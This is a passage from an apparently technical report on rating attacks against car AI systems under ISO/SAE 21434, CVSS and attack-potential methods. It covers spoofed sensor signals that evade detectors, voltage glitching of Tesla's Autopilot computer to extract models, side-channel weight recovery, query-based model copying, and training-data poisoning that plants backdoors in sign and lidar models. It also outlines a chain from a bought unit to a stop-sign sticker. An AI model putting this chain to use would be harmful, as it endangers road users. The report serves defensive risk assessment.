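The RAV4 thefts are evidence against the very low rating for a tap. CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-29389* (2023), the record from Croatia's computer emergency response team, lists a physical vector, low complexity and an exploitability score of 0.9. That matches the 0.91 in the table and means very low feasibility under Annex G. Thieves were using the attack on real cars before the record existed. Their success shows that needing to touch a car's wiring is not much of an obstacle by itself, though the lane-keeping attack may be harder.

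### Noisy and hidden attacks with the same risk

A detector changes what an attacker can get away with, but none of the three methods has an input for whether an attack triggers an alarm. The attacks that ud din and Ahmed tested show the consequence. The sums, feasibility ratings and risk values here are the published ones:

| Attack on the position signal | Largest displacement | Highest alarm rate | Sum | Feasibility | Risk |
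|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1.25 m | 2.4% | 8 | High | 5 |
| Model-based | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Withheld | 1.02 m | 100% | 1 | High | 5 |
| Random values | 24.88 m | 99.9% | 1 | High | 5 |
| Replayed recording | 23.17 m | 79.2% | 8 | High | 5 |
| Frozen at one value | 63.95 m | 66.2% | 1 | High | 5 |

Random values trigger an alarm on almost every sample and the model-free attack triggers one on hardly any, but both are rated high feasibility and given a risk of 5. The model-based attack is as well hidden as the model-free one but has a risk of only 3. A company that treated its risks in order of these values would deal with four attacks that its monitors already detect before it reached the model-based attack.

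The attack-vector method also gives all the attacks the same rating, since they need the same position in the network. Under CVSS, an analyst could argue that evading the detectors makes an attack more complex, because FIRST gives overcoming advanced exploit mitigation as a reason for high complexity. Over an internet connection, the hidden attack would then be rated medium for feasibility and a noisy one high, which is unhelpful. CVSS accounts for target-specific defences in its environmental metrics, which Annex G does not use.

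The omission is defensible because feasibility is about effort, and sending random values is easier than imitating normal driving. An alarm also prevents harm only if something responds in time, for example by switching off lane keeping and handing control to the driver. In the simulation, the car left its lane under the noisy attacks too. If a production car only stored the alarm for later analysis, a risk of 5 for both kinds of attack would be reasonable.

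If the car does respond, leaving detection out of the rating is harder to justify, because the detectors would then stop the obvious attacks and let the hidden ones through. Other rating schemes include detection. OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, counts it among the factors that determine how likely an attack is, along with how easily attackers can find and exploit a flaw. For ISO/SAE 21434, ud din and Ahmed propose a risk formula that includes the measured alarm rate. A team using the formula would need test results for the detectors in its own car, and a rate measured on conventional attacks would be of little use for rating an attack designed to look normal.

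## Reading a model out of the vehicle's computer

In an extraction attack, the attacker wants the model's parameters, whereas stickers, projected light and false sensor data leave the car's models untouched. One way to get the parameters is to attack the computer that runs the model. This requires physical access to the hardware, so the CVSS and attack-vector methods rate its feasibility very low, but the computer does not have to come from the target car.

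### The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack that gave them full control of the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. They used voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake, such as accepting software it should reject. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues had already used the technique in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) to bypass the boot security of an Nvidia chip found in Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems.

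The attack took little money but a lot of time. The students bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, and Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of their tools at about €600. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that they spent several months adjusting their circuit and then "countless hours" on experiments. Keysight thinks any professional hardware security laboratory could easily repeat the result with commercial test equipment. Keysight makes such equipment and so has an interest in this view, but it is plausible because the students used the most basic form of the technique.

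According to the abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the attack let the students extract code, user data and a board-specific key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers. They also recovered videos and GPS data from the car's former owner. Keysight adds that encryption kept some data inaccessible. None of these accounts lists a usable neural network among the results.

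The team later attacked Tesla's next Autopilot computer, which dates from 2023. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on one chip. At 33 attempts per second, the attack succeeded about every six seconds. The attack was mostly the same as before, and they found no new protection against it.

According to their slides, the car stores the weights (the parameters that make up most of a neural network) in encrypted form and decrypts them only inside the AI processor's secure memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, although the chip's own root keys seem to be safe. They conclude that glitching threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", and lets outsiders look for weaknesses to adversarial attacks. The evidence that outsiders can extract the models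 is weaker than the evidence that they can access the computer. They have broken into it cheaply and can do so repeatedly, but the slides present no decrypted model, and nobody has publicly shown a working copy of one.

*Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on an electric car's computer, describes one of ten published attacks that Breier and Hou reviewed. In seven, the attackers got in through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation, which requires measuring the chip while it calculates.

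### Recovering weights from power and radio emissions

An attacker who cannot read a model from storage can try to recover it by measuring the chip that runs it. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. In a side-channel attack, the attacker makes recordings of these variations, called traces, while the model processes known inputs, then works out which value of a weight best fits the traces.

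The best results so far cover very small parts of a model. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one weight exactly from a simple microcontroller. They needed 171 traces for a 99% success rate and 263 for 100%, after recording 50,000 traces to learn how the chip behaves. The network had only 67 weights, and they chose the easiest one to recover, which the chip multiplies directly by an input the attacker controls. They also used the same board for learning and for the attack, which avoids differences between chips of the same type.

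*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked a more realistic processor, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, made for robots and other embedded devices. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives two different figures for the average number of traces needed, 100,000 and 300,000. In the best case, combining several signals reduced the number to about 10,000. The attack required a probe at the bare chip, a high-end oscilloscope and specially chosen inputs.

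A car's perception model has many more layers, and depth turns out to be the main obstacle. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated the attack on complete, trained image classifiers. They first assumed perfect measurements without any noise, and counted the traces needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Traces without noise |
|---|---|---|
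| AES, a standard cipher, for comparison | 1 attacked | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | more than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, partly because the data vary less in deeper layers, which makes candidate weights harder to tell apart. Rounding also hides small differences between weights. The failed attempt on ResNet-18, a model more than ten years old, cost over $5,000 in computing.

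With realistic noise, an attack using 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and under 2% in the second. Recording that many traces would take less than five days if the model processed 30 images a second. The difficulty is that errors and noise leave almost no usable information after the first layer.

An attacker may do somewhat better than these results suggest. Qaiss and colleagues matched their noise level to that of an older attack that needed millions of traces, many more than *Kraken*. They also tested only 16-bit floating-point weights and left open whether integer weights, which Horvath and colleagues recovered, are easier to recover. Even so, they consider full recovery of the exact weights under realistic conditions an open problem and think it will need new techniques, not just better measurements.

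### Breier and Hou's ratings of hardware steps

Breier and Hou have published attack-potential ratings for four kinds of hardware attack on components without specific countermeasures. The first attacker in this table has unlimited access to a unit:

| Hardware step | First attacker | Follower with own or spare unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower who is a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
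| Voltage glitch on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Power analysis of a cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic fault on a boot or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The attack-vector and CVSS methods rate all 16 cases very low. The attack-potential method rates the open port high throughout, although a third party's 13 points are the maximum for a high rating. The three follower columns differ only in the window of opportunity.

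Breier and Hou name proprietary models among the assets to protect, but they derived these values from attacks on firmware, keys and access checks. Some of the levels also fit a stored model:

- **Equipment:** Specialised (4) fits voltage glitching, given the €600 tools.
- **Window of opportunity:** Unlimited (0) fits an attacker with a spare unit, provided that all cars of the type use the same model.
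- **Knowledge:** Public (0) fits the way in, because outsiders made the published attacks without confidential information. It also fits the model's format and structure if the attacker can work them out from the unit.

The ratings for elapsed time and expertise carry over less well. A follower is rated as proficient and needing one week, which is reasonable for repeating a known glitch. But the attacker then has to decrypt the model and convert it into a form they can run and analyse. Keysight reports that reverse engineering the extracted code at TU Berlin was laborious because of proprietary formats. Decryption and conversion could easily require an expert and several more weeks.

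The first attacker's levels are also too low for the Autopilot case. Breier and Hou allow up to a month for a voltage glitch, partly because an earlier team read an instrument cluster's complete firmware in about three days. The TU Berlin students needed several months, which raises the time score from 4 to 17 and the sum from 14 to 27, so the feasibility rating drops from medium to very low.

The rating for power analysis of a cipher does not apply to recovering a model's weights. Its sum of 8 is based on a published procedure that a proficient person can repeat in a week, and no such procedure exists for a complete model. The rating can apply to recovering the key that encrypts the model. An attacker who gets that key can decrypt the whole file without recovering the weights one by one.

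The following ratings are original. They are for obtaining a working copy of a model from a spare unit:

| What the attacker has to do | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an unencrypted model in a known format through an open debug port | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | High |
| Read the same model by repeating a known glitch | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High |
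| Repeat a known glitch, then decrypt or decode the model, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| The same, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Recover all the weights through a side channel | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 31 | Very low |

The last row is an estimate for an attack nobody has completed. The medium rating is close to the boundary and would become high if a proficient attacker could do the decoding. The published evidence does not show which of the two decoding times is right for Autopilot.

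### Why a spare unit is enough

An attacker who wants to change the software in a stranger's car has to get to that car, remove its computer and put it back unnoticed. Press reports on the TU Berlin attack gave this as a reason not to worry. Hackread cites *Der Spiegel*'s view that attacks on other people's parked Teslas are unlikely, and Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress* explains that the attacker would have to reinstall the hardware afterwards.

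An attacker who wants to copy a model that all cars share can buy any unit of the same type and work on it at home for as long as they like. They can destroy the unit in the process, and no owner will notice it missing. For this reason, Breier and Hou give an attacker with a donor unit the same unlimited window of opportunity as a car's owner. This reasoning does not apply to secrets that differ between cars. The board key from the scrapped Tesla identifies only that board, so it would not let the attacker pose as another car.

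A spare unit may contain an old version of the model, and a scrapped one may no longer receive updates. An attacker who needs the current version can use their own car, which also gives them an unlimited window of opportunity. If the manufacturer used a different model in every car, the attacker would need the victim's unit, but training and testing thousands of models would hardly be practical.

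CVSS and the attack-vector method give every physical attack a very low feasibility rating. This is more misleading here than for most hardware attacks because an attacker can order the part and open it in a private workshop, with easy access and little risk of getting caught. Physical access is more of an obstacle for an attacker who has to tamper with a victim's car.

The attack-potential method can also end up with a fixed rating. According to Breier and Hou, ThreatSurf, a tool for automating these assessments, always rates firmware extraction through hardware as needing bespoke equipment and a difficult window of opportunity. Those two levels add 17 points, while specialised equipment and an unlimited window would add 4 for the Autopilot board.

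Side-channel research may eventually complicate the choice of attack vector as well. Horvath and colleagues picked up emissions from a desktop graphics card 100 cm away, through glass. If an attacker could recover a model at that distance without touching the computer, an analyst could argue that the vector is not physical. The feasibility rating would then rise, even though working from a distance would not help an attacker who buys the computer as a spare part.

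### From a copied model to an attack on other cars

A stolen model can help an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign with a sticker. Most published stickers fail on most production cars, partly because their designers worked on other models. With a copy of the car's own model, the attacker can design the sticker in a white-box attack and test it as often as they like before printing it. The complete attack path is:

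1. Buy a computer of the right type.
2. Get into it and obtain a working copy of the model.
3. Design a sticker that makes this model miss a stop sign.
4. Put the sticker on a sign where cars of that type drive past.

No published study appears to have carried out this whole path on a production car. The most direct evidence that the copy would help comes from Qaiss and colleagues, who kept the layers they had recovered from a model and retrained the rest. Misleading images made on the resulting copy fooled the original more often than images made on a model trained from scratch, and each additional recovered layer helped. However, they recovered those layers without noise and tested small digital images, not printed stickers.

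Even if the attacker had a perfect copy of the model, the attack could fail, because the camera sees the sticker from changing angles and many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. The attacker may also need the software that prepares camera images for the model and processes its output, and would have to extract it from the same unit.

The next table gives original ratings for the full chain and for later attackers who can skip part of it. The steps combine as in the earlier cases. The window of opportunity is rated easy (1) because the attacker has to reach the sign. The final column applies if the analyst classifies a sign's attack vector as local or adjacent.

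| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Attack potential | CVSS and attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chain, new glitch, up to 6 months | 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 30 | Very low | Very low |
| Complete chain, known glitch, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | Very low |
| Complete chain, known glitch, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium | Very low |
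| Model already copied, sticker designed within 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | Low or medium |
| Working sticker already available | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1–5 | High | Low or medium |

A new glitch requires multiple experts (8) because the attacker needs expert skills in both hardware and machine learning. A known glitch requires expert skills only in machine learning.

The result again depends mostly on the time factor. Suppose that getting in takes one week, decoding the model takes two, and designing the sticker takes another two. Each step fits within a month, but together they take five weeks, which raises the sum from 15 to 28 and lowers the risk value for severe harm from 4 to 2. For an attacker who starts with a published glitch and an encrypted model, 28 is probably the better estimate, because finishing everything in a month would be quick.

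The chain also gives a better account of what the attacker needs to know. An analyst who looks only at the sticker would treat the model as confidential information and add 7 points, for a sum of 18 if the work takes a month. In the chain, the attacker extracts the model from a part that anyone can buy. The points for time, expertise and equipment already cover the effort of extraction, so adding the 7 points would count it twice.

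### Rating only one end of the chain

Putting up the finished sticker scores 1 point, which means high feasibility and a risk of 5 if the harm is severe. That rating is too high while nobody has a working sticker. It also directs attention to the step the carmaker can do least about, since no carmaker can guard every stop sign. The carmaker can close debug ports, protect the boot process against glitches and encrypt the model, but these measures don't affect a rating that leaves out the work needed to make the sticker.

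Leaving out the extraction also raises the CVSS and attack-vector ratings, from very low to low or medium, because extraction is the only step with a physical vector. An analyst who discovers that the attacker must first open a computer will therefore lower the risk to 2, whether opening it takes ten minutes or a year.

Rating only the extraction has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the harm to road users. If the company has no impact category for its own assets, the theft has negligible impact, and the risk is 1 even if the model can be read through an open debug port. This could easily happen if one team assesses the model's confidentiality and another assesses attacks on signs. The first team would report a risk of 1. If the second treated the model as strictly confidential (11), its sum for a month's work would be 22, which gives a low feasibility rating and a risk of 3. Neither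 team would find the one-month chain with a risk of 4.

### Counting the one-time cost

The attacker only has to extract the model once and can then use the copy against every car that runs the same model. The attack-potential method has no way to spread the €600 tools and months of work over many attacks. It counts them in full for the first sticker, whether the attacker plans to put up one or a thousand.

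The most sensible approach is to rate the attack twice, counting the extraction in full for an attacker who still has to do it and leaving it out for one who can get a copy of the model. The assessment should include both ratings and note which steps an attacker with a copy can skip, along with the evidence for this. Dividing the points by an expected number of targets would be a poor alternative, because the points do not measure money or hours and nobody knows how many attacks will follow.

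The choice of rating should depend on how long the decision lasts. If no copy is in circulation, the complete chain describes the threat today. But a carmaker chooses a chip and its boot protection years before the last car leaves the road and can't easily replace them after a leak, so the follower's rating is more appropriate for those choices. Breier and Hou likewise rate the follower in most cases, and they warn against counting an attack's reach twice. The shared model already gives the attacker an unlimited window of opportunity, so it should not also raise the impact rating.

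If a software update includes a retrained model, stickers designed on the old copy may stop working, and the attacker may have to extract the new model. If the hardware is unchanged, they would not have to develop the glitch again, and they already know the format, so the extraction might take days. Regular retraining therefore helps only if the old stickers work poorly on the new model and each new extraction still takes significant work.

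## Copying a model by querying it

An attacker can copy a model without opening the computer that runs it. They give the model many inputs, record its outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. The substitute has different parameters, but if it behaves similarly enough, the attacker can use it to design stickers or light patterns to attack the original. Gupta and Passerone list such copying among the threats to vehicle vision.

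The attacker might query a carmaker's cloud service over the internet, or sit in their own car and read the model's answers off the dashboard. On plausible assumptions, all three methods rate the cloud service as the easier target. But the attack-vector rating does not depend on how many answers the attacker needs or how quickly they arrive.

### What determines the number of queries

The usual measure of a copy is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the two models agree:

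F = (number of test inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / n

Here f is the target, g is the substitute and n is the number of test inputs. Repeating the target's mistakes raises the substitute's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested 180 attack set-ups against each of three image classifiers, which sorted small photographs into ten classes. The attacker saw only the final label. This table gives the fidelity of one type of substitute, trained on answers from the most accurate target:

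| Queries | Target's own training data | Similar photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 94.1% | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

The attacker's data mattered as much as the number of queries. Using the target's own training data, 10,000 queries produced a better copy than 45,000 queries with similar photographs. Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 20,000 made the copy slightly worse when the attacker used generated images. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that one method's copies of language models also became much less capable when the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

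An attacker needs fewer queries when the model returns more information. A label identifies only the top class, while scores also show how close the other classes were. Oliynyk and colleagues report that every earlier study comparing the two found that scores gave better copies. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that copying from labels alone can still work but may take more queries.

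An attacker without realistic data also has trouble judging how accurate the substitute model is. In the experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a substitute trained on generated images scored 97.7% on the attacker's own test images but 73.8% on real ones. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that the substitute's accuracy goes up and down during training and that the attacker cannot tell which version is best. The paper's method reduces these swings.

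A high-fidelity copy is not necessarily useful for evasion. For the most accurate target model, the closest copy reproduced 98% of the target's correct answers but only 51% of its wrong ones. A sticker works by causing wrong answers, so agreement on ordinary images is weak evidence that a sticker designed on the copy will fool the original.

### No published copy of a production car's model

No published experiment appears to have copied a production car's model, or a carmaker's cloud service, by querying it. The closest work copies object detectors that researchers trained themselves. In *Bounding-box Watermarking*, Koda and Morikawa (2024) trained a detector for traffic signs and lights on 3,298 images, then trained copies on its outputs for 692 others. They also copied a pedestrian detector, using 2,276 images for the original and 450 for the copies.

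These numbers are small partly because the attacker had images from the same collection as the original's training data. A detector's answer also contains more information than a classifier's label, because it includes the position and size of every object. Even so, when the attacker used a different type of detector for the pedestrian copy, it scored only 11.7% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The study was designed to test a way of recognising stolen models, so it provides little evidence of how good a copy a determined attacker could make.

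Attacks that query a driving system while it operates are too slow, according to *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). An attacker with a good copy of the model could prepare the attack beforehand, just as they could with a model read from hardware.

### Eight extraction attacks scored by language models

The published CVSS scores for extraction concern chatbots. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models and classed eight of them as model extraction. Those eight recover training data, personal data or users' prompts. None produces a working copy of the model, so they fall outside extraction as defined here.

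Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, assigned the scores. The researchers reviewed the reasoning, questioned the systems about apparent mistakes and combined the three results. They had tried this procedure on nine known software flaws, and the exploitability metrics matched the official ones for eight. This is limited evidence that the procedure works, because the official scores were already public and the systems may have learned them in training.

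In the combined scores, all eight attacks have a network vector and require neither privileges nor user interaction. Only complexity varies. Applying Annex G's formula gives three attacks an E of 3.89, which is high, and five an E of 2.22, which is medium. The individual scores give quite different results:

| Source of the metrics | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
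| Perplexity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined scores | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The three systems agreed on complexity for only one attack. GPT-4o rated complexity high for all eight attacks and rated the privileges required as low for five, so those five received low feasibility ratings. The combined ratings therefore depend at least as much on how the systems applied the two CVSS definitions as on the attacks.

The attack-vector method would rate all eight high. Mansour Bahar and Wazan recorded a network vector for 55 of the full set of 56 and concluded that this metric cannot distinguish attacks on language models. They got this result partly because they studied online services, but a carmaker's cloud service would have the same problem.

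### A copied email filter

One official vulnerability record does describe a copied model in a commercial product. Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' email, wrote its scores, not just labels, into message headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the classifier and use it to write malicious emails that the filter would rate favourably. The attack follows the same steps as copying a car's model to design a sticker.

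The security company Intruder lists the CVSS 3.1 metrics as network attack vector, high attack complexity, no privileges required and no user interaction. These give an exploitability score of 2.2, so the feasibility rating under Annex G would be medium.

The full CVSS score is only 3.7 out of 10, which *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also classes as low. That rating can't be transferred to a TARA, because the score includes the damage. The metrics count a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, although the attacker's goal, according to the description, is to deliver malicious email. As with a model read from hardware, scoring only the theft leaves out the harm that the copy makes possible.

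### Rating a cloud service and a dashboard

Suppose a carmaker runs an internet service that takes an image of a traffic sign and returns the sign's type. The model behind the service also runs in the company's cars, where the dashboard displays the result. The ratings below are this report's own and cover only copying the model, not using the copy later.

For the cloud service, the starting assumptions are an elapsed time of up to a month (4), an expert attacker (6), public knowledge (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The sum is 11, so feasibility is high. Public knowledge fits a service with published instructions for outside developers. If only the carmaker's partners have the instructions, knowledge is restricted (3), the sum rises to 14 and feasibility drops to medium.

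An owner who uses the dashboard has an unlimited window of opportunity (0) but gets only one answer per observation. If the attack takes up to six months (17) and an expert (6), with public knowledge and standard equipment, the sum is 23 and feasibility is low. Neither the dashboard's rating nor the cloud service's would change if the work took a proficient attacker instead of an expert. If it took multiple experts (8), feasibility would stay high for the cloud service, at 13, but drop to very low for the dashboard, at 25.

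The time level for the dashboard is much less certain, because it depends on how good the copy has to be. Suppose the owner can make one observation a minute for eight hours a day, and the cloud service allows 1,000 queries a day. Both attackers also need a week to prepare the images and train the substitute. The number of queries then determines the rating:

| Queries | Fidelity with similar photographs | Cloud service with daily limit | Dashboard |
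|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 8 days, sum 11, high | 9 days, sum 10, high |
| 5,000 | 84% | 12 days, sum 11, high | 17 days, sum 10, high |
| 10,000 | 86% | 17 days, sum 11, high | 28 days, sum 10, high |
| 20,000 | 89% | 27 days, sum 11, high | 49 days, sum 23, low |
| 45,000 | 92% | 52 days, sum 24, low | 101 days, sum 23, low |

The fidelity figures come from the experiments on small photographs, so they do not show how many queries it would take to copy a sign model. Still, they show that the feasibility rating is sensitive to how faithful a copy the attacker needs. Going from 10,000 observations to 20,000 raises the copy's fidelity by less than three percentage points but lowers the dashboard's feasibility from high by two levels.

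A real dashboard would probably be harder to learn from than this calculation suggests. It shows the output of the whole system, which may keep a sign in memory or use map data, so many of the model's errors never reach the display. The initial low rating is therefore reasonable, but no experiment confirms it.

### Accounts and query limits

If attack complexity is low, requiring an ordinary account reduces the cloud service's CVSS exploitability value E from 3.89 to 2.84. This lowers feasibility from high to medium, even if anyone can open an account in a minute. The attack-potential sum can stay at 11, because registering adds almost no work. An account that comes only with the purchase of a car is a greater obstacle, but the CVSS privileges metric gives both kinds of account the same value.

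Query limits are a more direct defence, but none of the methods has an input for them. An analyst can account for a limit only through elapsed time, the window of opportunity or attack complexity, and each choice has a different effect:

- **Elapsed time:** The limit matters only if it pushes the work past a month. The sum then rises from 11 to 24, and the rating falls from high to low.
- **Window of opportunity:** Treating the limited access as a moderate window gives 14, which is medium. A difficult window gives 20, which is low.
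- **Attack complexity:** Changing complexity from low to high reduces E from 3.89 to 2.22 without an account and from 2.84 to 1.62 with one. Feasibility drops by one level in both cases.

A query limit is best counted under elapsed time, since it mainly makes the attacker wait. An analyst who also changed the window of opportunity to moderate would count the same delay twice and reach a total of 27, which means very low feasibility. The complexity metric fits less well because it has only two levels, so a limit of 100 queries a day and one of 10,000 would have the same effect on the rating.

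If the limit applies to each account, an attacker with two accounts can collect 45,000 answers in 23 days instead of 45, which brings the sum back to 11. A limit on requests would also slow an attacker less if the service returned explanations or scores than if it returned only labels, because a single request for an explanation can involve many evaluations of the model (*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, 2026).

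The ratings do not clearly account for other defences. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes systems that monitor queries for abnormal patterns. If the service blocks the attacker's account, the analyst can rate the window of opportunity as smaller. A fee per query would also deter some attackers, but none of the methods includes the attacker's financial costs.

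Koda and Morikawa's watermark should not affect attack feasibility, because it helps the owner prove a theft afterwards but does not stop an attacker from using the copy to design stickers. Their service slightly changes the size of the boxes around a few objects, and copied models reproduce the change. Enlarging the boxes by 20% for about 3% of objects was enough to distinguish copied sign detectors perfectly from independently trained ones.

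### The same order for different reasons

The attack vector for the cloud service is clearly network. For the dashboard, local fits because the owner uses the car's normal functions to obtain information, but physical is arguable because they have to sit in the car and present images to its camera. The next table adds a third target, a diagnostic interface in the attacker's own car that returns answers quickly. Its attack potential sum is based on up to a month of work, an expert attacker, restricted information, an unlimited window of opportunity and specialised equipment.

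| Target | Attack potential | Attack vector | CVSS, low complexity | CVSS, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, no account | 11, high | High | 3.89, high | 2.22, medium |
| Cloud service with account | 11, high | High | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low |
| Cloud service with account, 52 days | 24, low | High | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low |
| Dashboard, local | 23, low | Low | 2.52, medium | 1.44, low |
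| Dashboard, physical | 23, low | Very low | 0.91, very low | 0.52, very low |
| Diagnostic interface, physical | 17, medium | Very low | 0.91, very low | 0.52, very low |

Under the starting assumptions, with no account required, all three methods rate the cloud service as easier to attack than the dashboard if complexity is the same for both. If the cloud service requires an account and the dashboard's vector is local, the CVSS ratings are equal, although E is still slightly higher for the cloud service.

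This agreement does not validate the attack-vector method, because the remote target just happens to be the faster one to query in these two cases. The dashboard is slow because it gives one answer at a time, and it would be just as slow if the attacker could read it remotely. An attacker gets answers sooner from the diagnostic interface than from the cloud service with a strict query limit, so attack potential rates the interface as easier to attack, at 17 points against 24. The attack-vector method still rates feasibility as high for the cloud service and very low for the interface. CVSS also rates the cloud service as easier to attack, whichever complexity level the analyst uses for both.

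## Poisoned training data for a traffic sign classifier

An attacker who can change a model's training data can add a backdoor without copying the model or opening a car's computer. The altered examples teach the model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor. If they don't, the carmaker installs it in every car that receives the model.

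Creating the altered examples takes little time or money, but getting them into a carmaker's training set is much less certain. The three rating methods treat this second step very differently.

### A backdoor in 17 minutes

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a backdoor attack on a small neural network that classifies German traffic signs. They poisoned half of the training images and assigned them to a single class. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. Training and attack together took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. They also counted 21 steps: 10 for what the attacker has to know, 6 for reaching the goal and 5 for making the model choose a specific or random wrong class.

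If these measurements are taken at face value, the attack is very easy. It takes less than a day (0 points) and standard equipment (0), and a proficient attacker (3) can use a public software toolbox (0) on their own computer (0). The total is 3 points, so feasibility is high.

Schröder and Breier already had the training set. Their examples of steps include choosing a backdoor and training a stand-in classifier, but not getting data past a carmaker's staff. Counting steps would not capture that difficulty, because choosing a backdoor and breaking into a server would each count as one step. They also left out countermeasures to find the greatest possible damage and the least possible effort. They report time, hardware and steps as separate values.

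The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret, because Schröder and Breier give one accuracy for the poisoned model without separating images that contain the trigger from those that don't. A good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, and no carmaker would knowingly release a model that misreads 94% of signs. They also describe 70 sign classes, although their network has only 43 outputs. The experiment shows what an attacker can do with full control over half of the data, which is far more than an outsider is likely to have.

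Later that year, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviewed over 170 papers and listed attacks during training among the areas that need more research. It rated the exposure and severity of attacks but, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, did not include a complete TARA.

### How much poisoned data is enough

How much training data an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's goal. Making the model fail on all signs may require altering nearly every image. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) added faint patterns to German traffic sign images to keep a classifier from learning what the signs look like. Accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6% when they altered every training image, but stayed above 90% when they left just 5% of the images clean.

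A backdoor needs much less poisoned data, because the model only has to learn one extra association. Four studies report high success with small shares of poisoned data. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) attacks lidar detectors. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that predicts how a traffic scene will continue. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a driving model that combines camera images with text. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) covers robots that follow spoken or written instructions, not cars.

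| Model under attack | Poisoned share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector, PointPillars | 0.5% | 73% |
| Lidar detector, SECOND | 10% | 47.5% |
| Traffic scene prediction | 2.5% | 70% |
| Traffic scene prediction | 5% | 86% |
| Driving model with text | 2.5–10% | 87–90% on average |
| Robot control | 1% | 78% |

The lidar result is the most striking, because the attackers poisoned only 16 of 3,260 frames (0.5%) and left all the labels correct. The trigger is a cluster of extra lidar points that makes the detector report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car. However, a random cluster of the same size succeeded 42% of the time on PointPillars, and on SECOND it did better than the optimised one. With either cluster, PointPillars almost never recognised the pedestrian or cyclist. Much of the danger may therefore come from the extra points rather than careful poisoning. The tests were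 simulations, and nobody has built the object that would produce these points. The poisoned detector scored 6.1 percentage points lower on ordinary data, which a tester might notice.

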